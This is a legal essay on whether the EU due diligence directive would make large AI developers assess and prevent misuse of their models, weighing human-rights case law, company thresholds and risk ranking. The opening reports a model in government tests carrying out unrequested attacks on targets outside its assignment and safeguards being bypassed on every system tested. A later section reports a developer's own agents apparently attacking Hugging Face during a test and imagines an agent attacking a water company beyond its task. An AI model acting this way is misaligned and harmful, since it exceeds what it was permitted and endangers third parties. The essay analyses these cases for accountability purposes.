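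The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that non-experts with access to AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for a demanding biological procedure as those with only the internet. The institute also found ways around the safeguards of every system it had tested, which makes it harder for the developer in the test case to assume that its safeguards will hold. In September 2026, the institute published results for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment. This is mainly evidence about control of the model rather than misuse, but it also shows what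 the model could do.

### The trial with novices

Someone with a written plan for a weapon may still be unable to make it, and the best evidence on this gap comes from Hong and colleagues' *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a series of laboratory tasks with either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

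A developer could fairly cite this trial, which was randomised and took place in a real laboratory. It suggests that a model's good results on written biology tests do not translate directly into practical help. If it were the only evidence, an authority would struggle to show that misuse by novices was a likely result of releasing a model from that period.

But the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, and even ten successes against five would not have been statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks. From the combined results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with plausible values ranging from a modest disadvantage to more than double.

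The trial also covered only novices and models from mid-2025. It did not test whether AI helps people with laboratory training, who are the subject of both Anthropic's finding and the test case. Models have improved a good deal since then, and no comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. By 2030 the trial will provide little evidence about a newly trained model, and a developer that relied on it to discount its own more recent test results would be in a weak position.

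The evidence is therefore strong enough that a leading developer has to examine biological and cyber misuse. It does not establish how likely an attack is, or that every capable model carries the same risk. What a company should have identified about a particular model will depend mostly on tests of that model.

### Whether a published warning settles the matter

Suppose the developer in the test case publishes a report of its results, releases the model anyway, and an attack follows. The victims' lawyers would treat the report as an admission. In *Öneryıldız* the Court relied on a warning that the authorities had disputed, whereas here the developer would have written the warning itself. The directive also requires companies to keep their due diligence records for at least five years, so the report and the tests behind it would probably still exist.

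The developer would reply that its report did not predict an attack. Companies often write that they "cannot rule out" a danger, which can be true even when the danger is very small. If every such sentence made a harm legally foreseeable, the most cautious companies would face the greatest legal risk, while those that wrote nothing would appear unaware of the danger. Tests with the safeguards switched off also evaluate a model that ordinary customers never receive. And some critics suspect developers of exaggerating their models' dangers to make them sound powerful.

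These objections have some force under the Strasbourg test, which requires a real risk, and *Osman* shows that judges do not treat every alarming remark as notice of a particular danger. The objections have less force under the directive. A company that describes a route to mass killing in its own report has identified a potential impact, so there is no need to ask whether it should have identified it. Whether the attacker's crime counts as the developer's impact is a separate question. If it does, the company can still dispute how likely the harm was and whether its safeguards were appropriate, but it cannot argue that it never noticed the danger.

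The weight given to a warning should depend on what the company found. A chief executive's remark that AI might one day threaten humanity does not identify an impact of any particular product. A company's statement that it "cannot rule out" an impact shows that it should investigate further, much as the early cancer studies did in Campania. The developer in the test case has found that a trained group gets materially further with the model, which is closer to the methane report.

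Once one developer has published a finding that a model of a certain ability helps people make weapons, the danger is also part of the information reasonably available to its competitors. A competitor with a similar model could not claim ignorance merely because it had run no tests of its own.

A warning alone does not discharge the duty. In *Öneryıldız* the Court said that informing the residents about the rubbish tip would not have been enough without more practical measures. The case for practical measures is stronger for a biological attack, because people at risk can do very little with a developer's report, whereas the residents could at least have moved away.

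### Whether the duty would discourage testing

A company's lawyers may well conclude that testing for dangers is legally riskier than not testing, because finding a danger creates a record and an obligation to act, while finding nothing brings little legal benefit. They might advise staff to test less, write less down, or publish only vague conclusions. This would be a serious loss, since much of what governments and researchers know about dangerous capabilities comes from developers' own reports. Other areas of law try to avoid this kind of disincentive. American federal courts, for example, do not accept repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them. The directive has no comparable protection for safety tests.

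But the words "should have been identified" remove much of the advantage of ignorance. A company that avoids testing is responsible for what a proper assessment would have found, and it has no results to show that the risk was small or that its safeguards worked. *Cannavacciuolo* supports this, since the Court refused to let Italy benefit from its failure to investigate. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate their models and assess systemic risks, so they cannot just stop testing. Government institutes and independent researchers can test a released model whether or not its developer wants them to.

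The threat to testing itself is therefore probably modest, but the threat to candour is greater. An authority can fairly easily show that a company ran no biological tests, but will find it much harder to show that the company chose an easy test, stopped before the results became clear, or described a worrying result in reassuring language. A company that does these things may look better on paper than one that investigates thoroughly and publishes what it finds.

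Supervisory authorities could reduce this problem by judging companies on how they responded to a test result rather than on having one. A thorough test followed by proportionate safeguards is good evidence that a company took appropriate measures, even if an attack later happens. The European Commission could say this in its forthcoming guidelines for companies.

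## Whether a stranger's misuse counts as the developer's impact

Suppose that two years after release, someone uses the test-case model to make a pathogen and spreads it in a railway station. Under Article 8(1), the developer had to look for that danger only if the deaths would arise from its own operations, those of a subsidiary, or those of business partners in its chain of activities. No subsidiary was involved in the attack. A claimant must therefore link the deaths to the developer's own operations or to those of business partners in its chain of activities, and this may be the weakest part of the argument.

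### Why the attacker is outside the chain

In the European Union's consolidated text, the chain of activities includes business partners' upstream work towards the company's goods or services, from extracting raw materials to developing the finished product. Downstream, it includes only the distribution, transport and storage of a product by partners acting for the company or on its behalf. It therefore includes a haulier that delivers a manufacturer's tyres, but not a motorist who drives on them.

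A customer's use of a model falls outside the developer's chain of activities. A firm that pays for access has a commercial agreement with the developer, which makes it a direct business partner under Article 3(1)(f). But a partner's operations matter only if they relate to that chain, and a customer who uses a model, whether to write advertisements or to plan a murder, is not distributing, transporting or storing it. A private subscriber is probably not a business partner at all, since the definition covers only an "entity".

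The upstream part of the chain's definition includes both products and services, while the downstream part includes only products. A file of model weights could be treated as a product, but a chatbot on the developer's own servers looks more like a service. If it is a service, even a reseller that offered it to the public might be outside the chain.

The downstream part also excludes export-controlled products once a government has authorised their export. These include weapons and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A missile manufacturer with an export licence therefore has no duty under the directive to follow what its distributor does with the missiles. AI models as such do not appear to be on the EU's dual-use list, but the dual-use regulation can require a licence for an unlisted item if the authorities warn the exporter that it may be meant for chemical, biological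 or nuclear weapons.

Under the directive, an arms exporter need not monitor its distributors if a public authority has approved the export. This exclusion gives a developer only limited support for arguing that it should not have to monitor its customers, because no authority licenses the release of a general-purpose model in this way. The exclusion also covers only the distributors' activities, so the manufacturer's own operations stay within the directive.

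### The developer's own operations

The claimant's better argument is based on the developer's own operations. The developer trains and tests the model, builds the safeguards, decides who gets access and often runs the servers. The directive does not define "own operations", but these activities fit any ordinary meaning of the term. If the model then helps somebody to kill, the claimant would argue that the deaths arise from those operations, so it does not matter that the attacker is outside the developer's chain of activities.

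Several provisions support counting a stranger's misuse as the developer's impact. "Arising from" describes where an impact originates, whereas Article 10(1)(b) uses "occur in" for impacts in the operations of a subsidiary or partner. A factory's waste, for example, can kill people who live far away and have never dealt with the company. Article 8(2) also requires companies to take account of risk factors at the level of "products and services". And the definition of stakeholders, which the legislature rewrote in 2026, includes people whose rights the company's products could directly affect, and products mostly affect outsiders when somebody uses them.

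Article 10(2)(d) is the most useful provision for the claimant. It requires companies, where relevant, to change their own strategies and operations, including "design and distribution practices". For an AI developer, changing the design could mean removing dangerous material from the training data or training the model to refuse certain requests. Changing distribution could mean checking customers' identities or keeping the weights private.

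But this provision lists measures against an impact and does not define which impacts count as the company's. The drafters may also have been thinking mainly of suppliers. For example, a clothing company that changes a design at the last minute can force a factory into illegal overtime, and it can prevent this by changing how it designs. One adopted recital links design and distribution practices to impacts upstream and downstream in the chain of activities, before and after the product is made. The word "after" helps the claimant a little, but the recital still refers to the chain of activities, which is the limit the claimant is trying to avoid.

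Article 10(1)(a) is a more serious obstacle. When a company chooses its measures, it must consider who may cause the impact: the company alone, the company jointly with a subsidiary or business partner, or only a business partner in its chain of activities. A terrorist who uses a model fits none of these categories well. The developer would argue that the legislature considered who might share in causing an impact and left out strangers.

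The claimant can answer that the list only guides the choice of measures, so it need not cover every impact. The claimant can also point out that the annex's example of guards includes public guards, who may have no commercial agreement with the company and no place in its chain of activities. If failing to control them is enough for the company to cause an impact, an impact "caused only by the company" can include a fatal shooting by someone else.

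Under another recital, a company can jointly cause an impact by substantially facilitating what a business partner does, but minor or trivial contributions do not count. The recital concerns partners, but a court could apply the same threshold to strangers. A model that repeats what is in any textbook would make a trivial contribution to an attack. The model in the test case gives help that is much closer to substantial facilitation.

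### Whether this would undo the downstream limit

Every use of a product follows from somebody's decision to make and sell it. If making and selling are a company's own operations, and everything customers later do with the product "arises" from them, the downstream limit excludes almost nothing. The developer would say that the claimant is using Article 8(1) to bring back what the legislators removed from the definition of the chain of activities.

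The drafting record supports the developer. The Commission's 2022 proposal used the wider term "value chain" and expressly included the use and disposal of the product. In their negotiating position of December 2022, the member states' governments replaced it with "chain of activities" and left out use, as does the adopted directive. The governments removed more than a duty to supervise business partners, because the Commission's definition listed use beside product development, among the activities related to the company's own production, and dealt with business relationships in a separate phrase. This counts against the argument a claimant might make that the governments only wanted to spare companies from supervising their customers.

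The treatment of banks supports the same conclusion. For regulated financial companies, the recitals exclude downstream partners that receive their services and products from the chain, so a bank need not examine its borrowers under the directive. Lending is clearly one of a bank's own operations. Governments fought over this exclusion for months, yet it would achieve very little if a killing at a mine counted as arising from the loan that paid for the mine. A court that accepted the own-operations route for AI would have to explain why the same route did not apply to banks.

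The opening recitals give the claimant limited help. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which contains the compromise text of March 2024, describes the directive's subject in recital 14 as impacts "connected with" a company's own operations. This wording is broader than "arising from", but a recital cannot widen an article. Recital 15 calls the main duties "obligations of means", so a developer would not be held responsible for every crime committed with its system. That limit eases concern about treating a stranger's misuse as an impact of the developer's own operations, but it does not show that this reading is correct.

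The downstream limit would still have a purpose if the route were open, because a company would still not have to investigate what its customers do, seek contractual assurances from them or check that they kept their promises. It would have to examine only its own product and decisions, which is a much smaller task. For example, a developer can test whether its model helps people to make a pathogen without knowing who its customers are.

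It would also be odd if harm during use never counted. If a manufacturer knowingly sold heaters that leaked carbon monoxide, the families who died would have been using the product, but their deaths would still seem to arise from the company's operations. The developer could reply that product safety law already covers heaters, and that the legislature may have been content to leave them to that law. The heater case also differs from deliberate misuse because nobody decides to kill.

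A sensible limit would treat an impact as arising from the company's own operations if the company gives its product a particular dangerous capability, knows or should know this, and could reduce the danger by changing its own conduct. This would distinguish an AI model from a bank loan, since the danger of a loan lies in the borrower's project rather than in the money. It would also exclude kitchen knives, which nobody can make safe without making them useless. But no article or recital contains this rule, so a court would have to develop it.

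The own-operations route is therefore available but limited. It works best for a danger that the developer has found in its own model, and poorly for a general worry about what customers may do. A court that gave most weight to the deletion of "use" could reject the route on a plausible reading of the text. The directive would then not oblige the developer to prevent a stranger's attack, even if every earlier step of the argument was correct.

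National legislatures could remove some of the doubt. Article 4, as amended, stops them from adding general due diligence duties that diverge from Article 8 and most of Article 10, but allows more specific rules for particular products, services or situations. A legislature could probably use this exception to require AI developers to assess misuse, whether or not the directive itself does.

### Subscribers, published weights and suppliers

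The strength of the route depends on how the attacker accesses the model. It is strongest when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer then receives the attacker's questions and its computers produce the answers, so its operations continue up to the moment of misuse. It can also filter requests, keep records and close accounts. The attacker is still outside the chain, but the claimant can point to the developer's own conduct on the day the attacker obtained the help.

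Business customers complicate this because many firms build applications on a developer's hosted model and offer them to the public, so the attacker may never have an account with the developer. Such a firm is the developer's direct business partner and might be distributing the model on the developer's behalf. More often it will be selling its own service for its own profit, which puts it outside the downstream part. But the developer's servers still produce the answers, so the misuse could still count as an impact of the developer's own operations.

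A stranger who downloads published weights has no contract with the developer. The developer may never learn that he exists, and he can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. These facts make the attack look more like his own doing. But publishing the weights is a distribution practice, and it is the developer's last chance to do anything about the danger. An authority would therefore have to focus on the decision to publish and on what the developer knew at the time.

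The website that hosts the weights may be a business partner that stores and distributes a product for the developer. If so, the website's activities are part of the chain, including whether it takes down altered versions advertised as having no safeguards. This does not bring in the person who downloads the file, just as storing goods in a warehouse does not bring in the people who buy them.

When a large European company buys an AI model instead of developing one, the AI developer is its upstream partner, because the model goes into the company's products or helps to develop them. A drug manufacturer that uses a model to design molecules is one example. The buyer must look for adverse impacts in the developer's operations so far as those operations relate to the buyer's own goods or services.

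Under the upstream part, the manufacturer would have to examine a developer that might itself be too small for the directive, but only for activities "related to" the production of the manufacturer's goods. Those include training the model and labeling its training data, but not offering a chatbot to the general public. The downstream limit therefore seems to remain for misuse of the public chatbot. If a terrorist used it, the manufacturer could fairly say that the crime had nothing to do with its drugs, even though it had bought access to the same model.

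A claimant might reply that one training run produced both the drug manufacturer's tool and the terrorist's. This is a reasonable argument about training, but it stretches the manufacturer's responsibility a long way, and in practice the manufacturer could do little about it.

- It may request information from the developer only where this is necessary. If the developer has fewer than 5,000 employees, it must also be unable to obtain the information reasonably by other means.
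- The developer may withhold trade secrets, except for essential information needed to identify an impact. It never has to disclose information that would endanger a state's essential security interests, which might cover detailed results of tests with biological weapons.
- The manufacturer must normally seek contractual assurances. As a last resort it may have to suspend the relationship, but not if suspension would do manifestly more harm than the impact itself.
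- What the manufacturer must do depends partly on its ability to influence the developer, and one customer among thousands has little influence over a leading AI company.

If the manufacturer turned the model into a chemistry assistant and sold it under its own name, it would be making its own design and distribution decisions, and so would be in much the same position as a developer.

### The opinion on arms companies

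The closest authority on a maker's responsibility for how criminals use its products concerns guns. In November 2022, Mexico asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which interprets the American Convention on Human Rights, what human rights law requires of states and arms companies when negligent business practices put weapons into criminals' hands. The Court adopted Advisory Opinion OC-30/25 on 3 December 2025 and issued it on 5 March 2026, according to *Inter-American Court of Human Rights Issues Opinion on Illicit Firearms Trafficking* (Neff, 2026).

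The Government of Mexico's *Request for an Advisory Opinion* (2022) relied on Article 6 of the Covenant as well as the American Convention, so it concerned the same right as the directive's annex. Mexico argued that the flow of guns across its border was the "foreseeable result of deliberate and informed decisions" about how to design, advertise, distribute and sell them. It accused American manufacturers of supplying any licensed dealer, including those with a record of illegal sales. It also argued that the manufacturers could not claim ignorance, because police regularly asked them to trace guns found at crime scenes.

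Mexico had raised similar complaints at a hearing of the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. The Government of Mexico's *Mexico takes part in an IACHR hearing* reports that participants criticised guns that lacked safety mechanisms or were easy to modify, as well as the lack of background checks on buyers and of any means of tracing weapons. Each complaint has a fairly close counterpart in AI. A model may have weak safeguards, strangers may be able to retrain it, and its developer may open accounts without checking identities or may keep no useful records.

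The Court held that states have a duty of due diligence over activities that may lead to illicit trafficking in firearms. Just Security's *Firearms Trafficking Comes to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights*, written by the legal adviser to Mexico's foreign ministry, explains what this means for companies. States must ensure that companies adopt compliance measures to avoid or minimise human rights risks (paragraph 91). Companies must take preventive measures to protect their workers and avoid harming the communities where they operate (paragraph 92). States must regulate measures to limit harm and provide accountability, and companies must carry them out (paragraphs 97 to 99). Victims must have effective judicial remedies, including across borders, when someone fails in their duty of prevention (paragraph 102).

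Before allowing arms imports or exports, states must also assess whether the weapons could facilitate serious human rights violations. ICIJ's *Human rights court calls on governments to crack down on weapons trafficking* (2026) quotes the Court's view that the "indiscriminate availability of firearms" threatens the right to life.

A claimant would use two points from the opinion to help answer the objection that a murderer's decision breaks every link between the killing and the company that equipped him. The Court readily connected a manufacturer's practices with the right to life even when a criminal fires the gun, and it expected prevention to begin with the supplier.

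But most of the duties still reach companies through the state. Although Mexico's first question was whether arms companies themselves bear international responsibility, the passages on oversight describe what states must make companies do. Paragraph 92 comes closest to a duty that companies owe directly, but it relies on earlier judgments about divers in Honduras and a smelting town in Peru. In those cases, the harm came from the companies' own activities.

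The Court had good reason to proceed in this way. It has no jurisdiction over companies, as Guzmán Mutis (2025) explains in *Corporate Duties of the Arms Industry at the Inter-American Court*, written before the opinion. In cases about a fireworks factory, a blood bank and a psychiatric clinic, it had held states responsible for their own failure to regulate or supervise, without treating the private party's acts as the state's. Guzmán Mutis argues that these cases left open whether a company can violate a right directly, because the Court never needed to decide the point.

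The Court also left a large gap on remedies. The US Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act shields gun companies from most claims over crimes that others commit with their products, and Mexico asked whether such immunity is compatible with human rights law. EJIL: Talk!'s *Organization of American States* includes the criticism that the Court built most of the framework for an answer but did not give one directly. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *The Inter‑American Court’s Warning Shot*, Judge Ricardo Pérez Manrique wrote in a concurring opinion that the Court had also said too little about harm abroad and the liability of parent companies.

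The US Supreme Court had already dismissed Mexico's lawsuit against the gun manufacturers in 2025. It had "little doubt" that some dealers made unlawful sales and that the manufacturers knew this. But it found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided and abetted those sales. Aiding and abetting requires more than knowing about unlawful sales and failing to stop them. An AI developer would welcome that reasoning, but the directive requires companies to act on risks long before they could count as accomplices.

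Advisory opinions are not binding, the United States has not ratified the American Convention, and the EU's Court of Justice has no duty to follow the Inter-American Court. The directive also weakens the comparison, because its legislators considered weapons and excluded their distribution from the chain of activities once a government had authorised the export. That makes it awkward for a claimant to use an opinion about supervising arms companies to widen a law that relaxes the supervision of arms distributors.

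The facts differ too. American authorities examined 25,884 guns from seizures in Mexico in 2024 and traced 18,249 of them to the United States, so the Court was dealing with a large and well-documented trade. An AI developer faces the possibility of a first mass-casualty attack. In one respect, though, due diligence suits the developer better than it suits the gun trade. Guzmán Mutis doubts that it can do much about sellers who knowingly supply cartels, since they already accept the risk. He thinks it more useful against diversion, where a lawful product ends up with people the seller never meant to supply. The developer in the test case does not want terrorists as customers and has an interest in finding out how they might gain access.

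### Cause, contribute and directly linked

A stranger's misuse fits much more easily into the UN Guiding Principles because they do not contain the directive's downstream limit. Under Principle 13, a company can be involved in harm in three ways. It can cause the harm through its own activities, contribute to harm that somebody else also helps to bring about, or do neither but have the harm directly linked to its operations, products or services through a business relationship. The commentary's definition of business relationships includes those with partners, suppliers and any other entity directly linked to the company's products.

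In the railway station attack, the attacker causes the deaths. A developer that released the model without reasonable safeguards has probably contributed to them. If the developer took every reasonable precaution and a paying customer still got around the safeguards, it is at most directly linked to the deaths. If the developer published the model's weights, it may have no business relationship with the attacker, so a claimant would have to show contribution.

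A company that contributes to harm should stop doing so, use its influence to reduce any remaining harm and help repair the damage. A company that is only linked to the harm should use its influence but need not provide a remedy. A linked company can become a contributing one over time. The UN human rights office advised in 2017 that a bank that knew of harm at a client's project and did nothing effective could eventually be contributing to it. A developer that kept receiving reports of dangerous use and changed nothing would be in a similar position.

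Companies do not always follow these standards. In a 2025 report on arms transfers, OHCHR, the UN human rights office, listed private companies' lack of due diligence among five kinds of gaps. The directive was meant to close such gaps by making due diligence compulsory, but it changed the Guiding Principles' categories.

Recital 5 of the March 2024 text mentions all three forms of involvement, but Article 10's own list of who may cause an impact leaves out strangers. Harm that a company is merely linked to therefore matters only if it comes from a subsidiary or a partner in the chain. Some commentators want authorities to interpret that list in line with the Guiding Principles. That is reasonable for deciding what counts as joint causation, but it cannot restore to the list customers whom the legislature left out.

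The claimant's remaining argument is that the developer contributed to the harm through its own fault, which is effectively the own-operations argument. A developer with adequate safeguards would then have no impact of its own to answer for, even if an attacker defeated them. But nobody knows before release whether the safeguards are adequate, and the developer has to examine the danger to find out. It therefore cannot leave misuse out of its assessment on the ground that a careful company would only be linked to the harm.

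### When the agent is the company's own

The annex's example of a company that fails to instruct or control its guards fits harm caused by a developer's own AI agents much better than it fits misuse. AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. A developer that runs agents for its own purposes gives them instructions, decides what they can access and can switch them off, which is similar to the authority it has over its guards. The developer has no such authority over a terrorist who has downloaded its model.

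OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concluded that the company's own agents, during a test of their hacking ability, had probably carried out the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody died, so the incident was not an abuse of the right to life. On OpenAI's account, it also involved no misuse by an outsider, because the agents were working for OpenAI when they carried out the attack.

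If agents in a similar test had disabled a hospital's systems and patients had died, the deaths would have arisen from the developer's own operations, because testing a model is one of them. A claimant would not have to discuss customers, distribution or the deletion of "use" from the 2022 proposal. The claimant could argue, as in the guards example, that the company had failed to give adequate instructions or maintain adequate control.

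The developer would gain very little by objecting that a computer program is not a guard and cannot abuse anybody's rights. If the agents are not like guards, they are part of the company's equipment, and a company is at least as responsible for equipment it operates as for people it hires. The developer would do better to show that its controls were reasonable and that the agents defeated them in a way nobody could have foreseen, though that defence would be harder to use if the same thing happened again.

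Some cases will fall between the two. A customer might give a hosted agent a lawful task, such as testing the security of its own network, and the agent might go on to attack a water company that neither the customer nor the developer meant it to touch. The customer's use is outside the chain of activities, but no murderer's decision comes between the developer and the harm, and the agent is running on the developer's servers under safeguards the developer designed. The own-operations route would be considerably easier to defend in this case than in the railway station case.

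## Which AI companies would owe the duty and what it would require

Even if a stranger's misuse can count as a developer's own impact, the European Union's directive requires only very large companies to act on it. Article 2 applies the duty to a company formed under a member state's law if it has more than 5,000 employees on average and a net worldwide turnover above €1.5 billion. A company formed elsewhere owes the duty if its net turnover in the Union exceeds €1.5 billion, regardless of its number of employees. The ultimate parent of a group also owes the duty if the group as a whole reaches the relevant threshold.

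Companies that earn royalties from franchises or licences have lower thresholds, but only where the licensees share a common identity and uniform business methods, as in a hotel chain. Selling access to an AI model does not normally meet this condition.

The directive covers a company once it has met the conditions in two consecutive financial years, and stops covering it only after two years in which it doesn't meet them. For foreign companies, the relevant turnover under Article 2(2) is from the year before the last financial year. When the national rules start to apply in July 2029, the last financial year will usually be 2028, so the relevant year will be 2027. Because of the two-year rule, a foreign developer's EU sales in both 2026 and 2027 will probably determine whether it owes the duty from the first day.

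### Which developers are large enough

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft each sell far more than €1.5 billion a year in the EU through advertising, cloud computing, software and retail. The threshold applies to all of a company's turnover, not only its AI revenue, so Alphabet would owe the duty for its Gemini models even if they earned nothing in Europe. xAI, the developer of Grok, merged with SpaceX in February 2026, according to Semafor's *OpenAI files to go public in major test of AI investment boom*. The duty could therefore cover xAI too, because SpaceX's satellite internet sales in the EU would count towards the group's total.

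OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to place because they do not appear to publish their EU revenue. At an assumed rate of $1.15 to the euro, €1.5 billion is about $1.73 billion. Dividing that by a company's total revenue gives the share of its sales that would have to come from the EU.

OpenAI's revenue was $13 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). Khaleej Times' *OpenAI files for US IPO after Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI claimed in March 2026 to be earning $2 billion a month. That would be $24 billion over a year without further growth. Anthropic, which has published a prospectus for its stock market listing, had revenue of $4.59 billion in 2025, according to CNA's *Anthropic's IPO*. The quarterly revenue figures in Sacra's *Anthropic* add up to about $33.2 billion for the first nine months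 of 2026.

| Developer and period | Revenue | Status of the figure | EU share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13bn | Press report, treated as unaudited | 13% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 rate over 12 months | $24bn | Company claim, unaudited | 7% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59bn | Annual figure from the prospectus | 38% |
| Anthropic, January to September 2026 | $33.2bn | Interim figures, treated as unaudited | 5% |

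Anthropic almost certainly fell below the EU sales threshold in 2025. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of its sales that year, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That leaves roughly $1.6 billion for all other countries, including Britain and Japan. The company has probably passed the threshold in 2026. If about a third of its sales still came from outside the United States, only about a sixth of those non-US sales would have to come from the EU to reach it.

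The little that Anthropic has published about Europe supports the same conclusion. In November 2025 it announced that its annualised revenue in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had grown more than ninefold in a year, according to CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich*. But it gave no amounts, as Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025) notes, and the region includes many countries outside the EU.

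OpenAI may have met the EU sales threshold in 2025, because it needed only 13% of its sales to come from the EU, which accounts for roughly a sixth of the world economy. At its March 2026 sales rate, it would need only 7%.

Sales through other companies complicate the calculation. In 2025 Anthropic made 47% of its sales, about $2.16 billion, through the cloud platforms of Amazon and Google, Business Standard reports. Anthropic records these sales as its own revenue and the platforms' fees as an expense. If a German manufacturer buys access to Anthropic's models through Amazon, the sale should therefore count towards Anthropic's turnover. But the directive's articles do not explain how to decide whether a sale took place in the Union. That could depend on where the customer is or which Amazon subsidiary sends the bill.

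Mistral, the best-known European developer, is a French company with far fewer than 5,000 employees, so it would owe nothing under the directive, no matter how much it sold or how capable its models were. The employee threshold favours European developers because AI companies earn a great deal with few staff. Anthropic had only about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. A French company with the same revenue and 4,900 employees would not owe the duty.

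The thresholds also do not depend on how dangerous a model is. A foreign laboratory that publishes its model weights for free may have almost no EU turnover, even though the model in the test case would be hardest to control once its weights were published.

### Who would supervise an American developer

Anthropic is a Delaware company, according to the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so it would come under the rules for foreign companies. If such a company has a branch in only one member state, that state's authority supervises it. If it has several branches or none, the authority in the member state where it has the highest turnover does. Tech.eu reports that Anthropic has its regional headquarters in Dublin and offices in Paris and Munich. Ireland would therefore not automatically supervise it, although Ireland often leads data protection cases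 against American technology companies.

A foreign company must also appoint a representative in the EU to deal with the authorities. They can demand documents from the company and carry out inspections within the EU. The directive gives them no power to inspect a laboratory in San Francisco, so they would depend heavily on the developer's own records.

### Identifying the danger

Suppose the developer in the test case is an American company above the threshold. In its scoping exercise under Article 8, the company might list the treatment of workers who label training data, the mining of metals for chips, data centres' water use, and biological misuse of the model.

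The company's statements to investors are also reasonably available information at this stage. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that 94 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's prospectus concern risk factors, including that AI models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The statement is very general, but a developer that had warned its shareholders about catastrophic risks could hardly omit them from its list for the supervisory authority.

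The developer has already done much of the in-depth assessment that comes next, by testing how much the model helps a trained group. It would still have to assess each way of releasing the model separately, because filters that work on its own servers may be useless once other people can alter the weights. It should also pay skilled people to try to defeat the safeguards, since the results so far show only that the safeguards reduce the model's help.

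Article 13 requires the company to consult relevant stakeholders while it gathers this information. This is harder for a pandemic, which could harm anyone, than for a risk to factory workers. Where effective consultation is not reasonably possible, the company must also consult experts who can offer credible insights, which in the test case would mean specialists in biosecurity and public health. The company does not have to give them its trade secrets, and it would have good reason to keep the most dangerous details from the wider public.

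A leading developer would have to reassess its operations and measures much more often than every five years, the routine interval. Article 15 also requires a reassessment without undue delay after a significant change, and whenever there are reasonable grounds to believe that new risks may arise. A new model with greater biological abilities would meet both conditions, and developers often release several models a year.

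Under Article 14, people who reasonably believe an adverse impact might affect them can also complain to the company, and organisations such as human rights groups can complain on their behalf. If the complaint is well founded, the impact counts as identified and the company must act. A researcher who found a way around the safeguards could also report it anonymously or in confidence.

### Ranking a rare catastrophe

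A company that cannot deal with every impact at once must rank them by severity and likelihood, but the directive sets no formula for combining the two.

Suppose the release of a model creates a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills a million people. That is an average of 100 deaths a year. Suppose also that accidents on the developer's data centre building sites kill about five workers a year. Measured by average deaths, the attack is 20 times as serious as the accidents, although in almost every year only the accidents kill anyone.

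Over ten years, the chance of an attack would be about one in 1,000, while the accidents would kill about 50 workers. A company that prioritized preventing the attack would therefore almost always seem, in hindsight, to have made the wrong choice. The choice could still have been right, but it would be hard to defend to the workers' families.

The result also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. If the yearly chance of an attack were one in a million, attacks would cause an average of one death a year and the accidents would rank first. At one in 200,000, attacks and accidents would rank equally. Well-informed experts could easily disagree by more than this fivefold difference, so an authority should not accept or reject a ranking based on a single estimate. It could more usefully check whether the company considered a range of estimates and had evidence for them.

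Multiplying severity by probability is only one way to rank the two risks. An authority could put the attack first as soon as its probability was more than trivial, because it would be so much more severe. Or it could put the building workers first, because their deaths are nearly certain without better precautions. The Commission's forthcoming guidelines have to cover ranking and could settle which method to use.

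A company could rank its impacts correctly and still not know where its effort would save the most lives. If better filters halved the chance of an attack, they would prevent an average of 50 deaths a year, far more than any improvement on the building sites. If they reduced the chance by only 1%, they would prevent an average of one death a year, and a safety programme that saved four workers would achieve more.

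Article 9(4) prevents a company from being penalised merely because it has not addressed a less significant impact. But a developer large enough for the directive to apply can usually afford both better filters and safer building sites, so it would need an unusually good reason to postpone work on the filters until after the release.

### From safeguards to withholding the model

Once the developer has identified the danger, Article 10 requires the developer to take appropriate measures to prevent it, or to mitigate it adequately if it cannot be prevented immediately or at all. For the test case, the measures listed in Article 10(2) could mean the following.

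- Under a prevention plan with deadlines and indicators, the developer could measure how often skilled testers still get dangerous help.
- Besides changing the model's training and checking customers' identities, it could monitor accounts and open access in stages.
- It could ask cloud platforms that distribute the model on its behalf for contractual assurances that they will apply the same checks.
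- It could share information about attempted misuse with rivals, within the limits of competition law.

In staged access, the developer first offers the model to a few customers it has checked, and extends access only if the safeguards hold. This suits a danger that is severe but uncertain, because the developer can learn more before committing to a wide release. The developer might also offer the general public a version without the most sensitive biological capabilities and keep the full version for verified laboratories.

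Article 10 does not mention withholding a product, but Article 10(2)(d) covers changes to the company's own business plan and operations, which include cancelling or postponing a launch. That makes it a better basis for withholding a model than the article's last-resort measures, which may require the company to suspend or refuse to extend business relationships and are poorly suited to a public release.

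Appropriate measures have to match the severity and likelihood of the impact, so withholding a model is proportionate when the remaining danger is serious and no less drastic measure would reduce it enough. It would go too far to require withholding in every case on the ground that it is always possible and that mitigation is permitted only where prevention is not. By the same reasoning, a carmaker that foresaw fatal accidents would have to stop selling cars.

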